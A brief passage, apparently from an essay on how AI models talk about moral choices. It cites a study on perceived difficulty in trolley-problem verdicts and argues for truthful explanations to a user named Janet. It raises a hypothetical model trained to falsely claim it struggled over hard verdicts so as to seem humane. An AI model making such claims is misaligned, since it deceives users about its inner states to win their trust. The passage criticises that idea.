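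In one experiment by Everett and colleagues, participants thought better of a person who approved of pushing the man if the person said the decision had been very difficult, although they didn't send the person noticeably more money. A developer could easily train a model to say it had struggled with every hard verdict. Unless something in the model corresponded to that struggle, the claim would be a lie meant to make the model seem more humane. The model could instead truthfully tell Janet that if she goes, her mother will spend the week alone.
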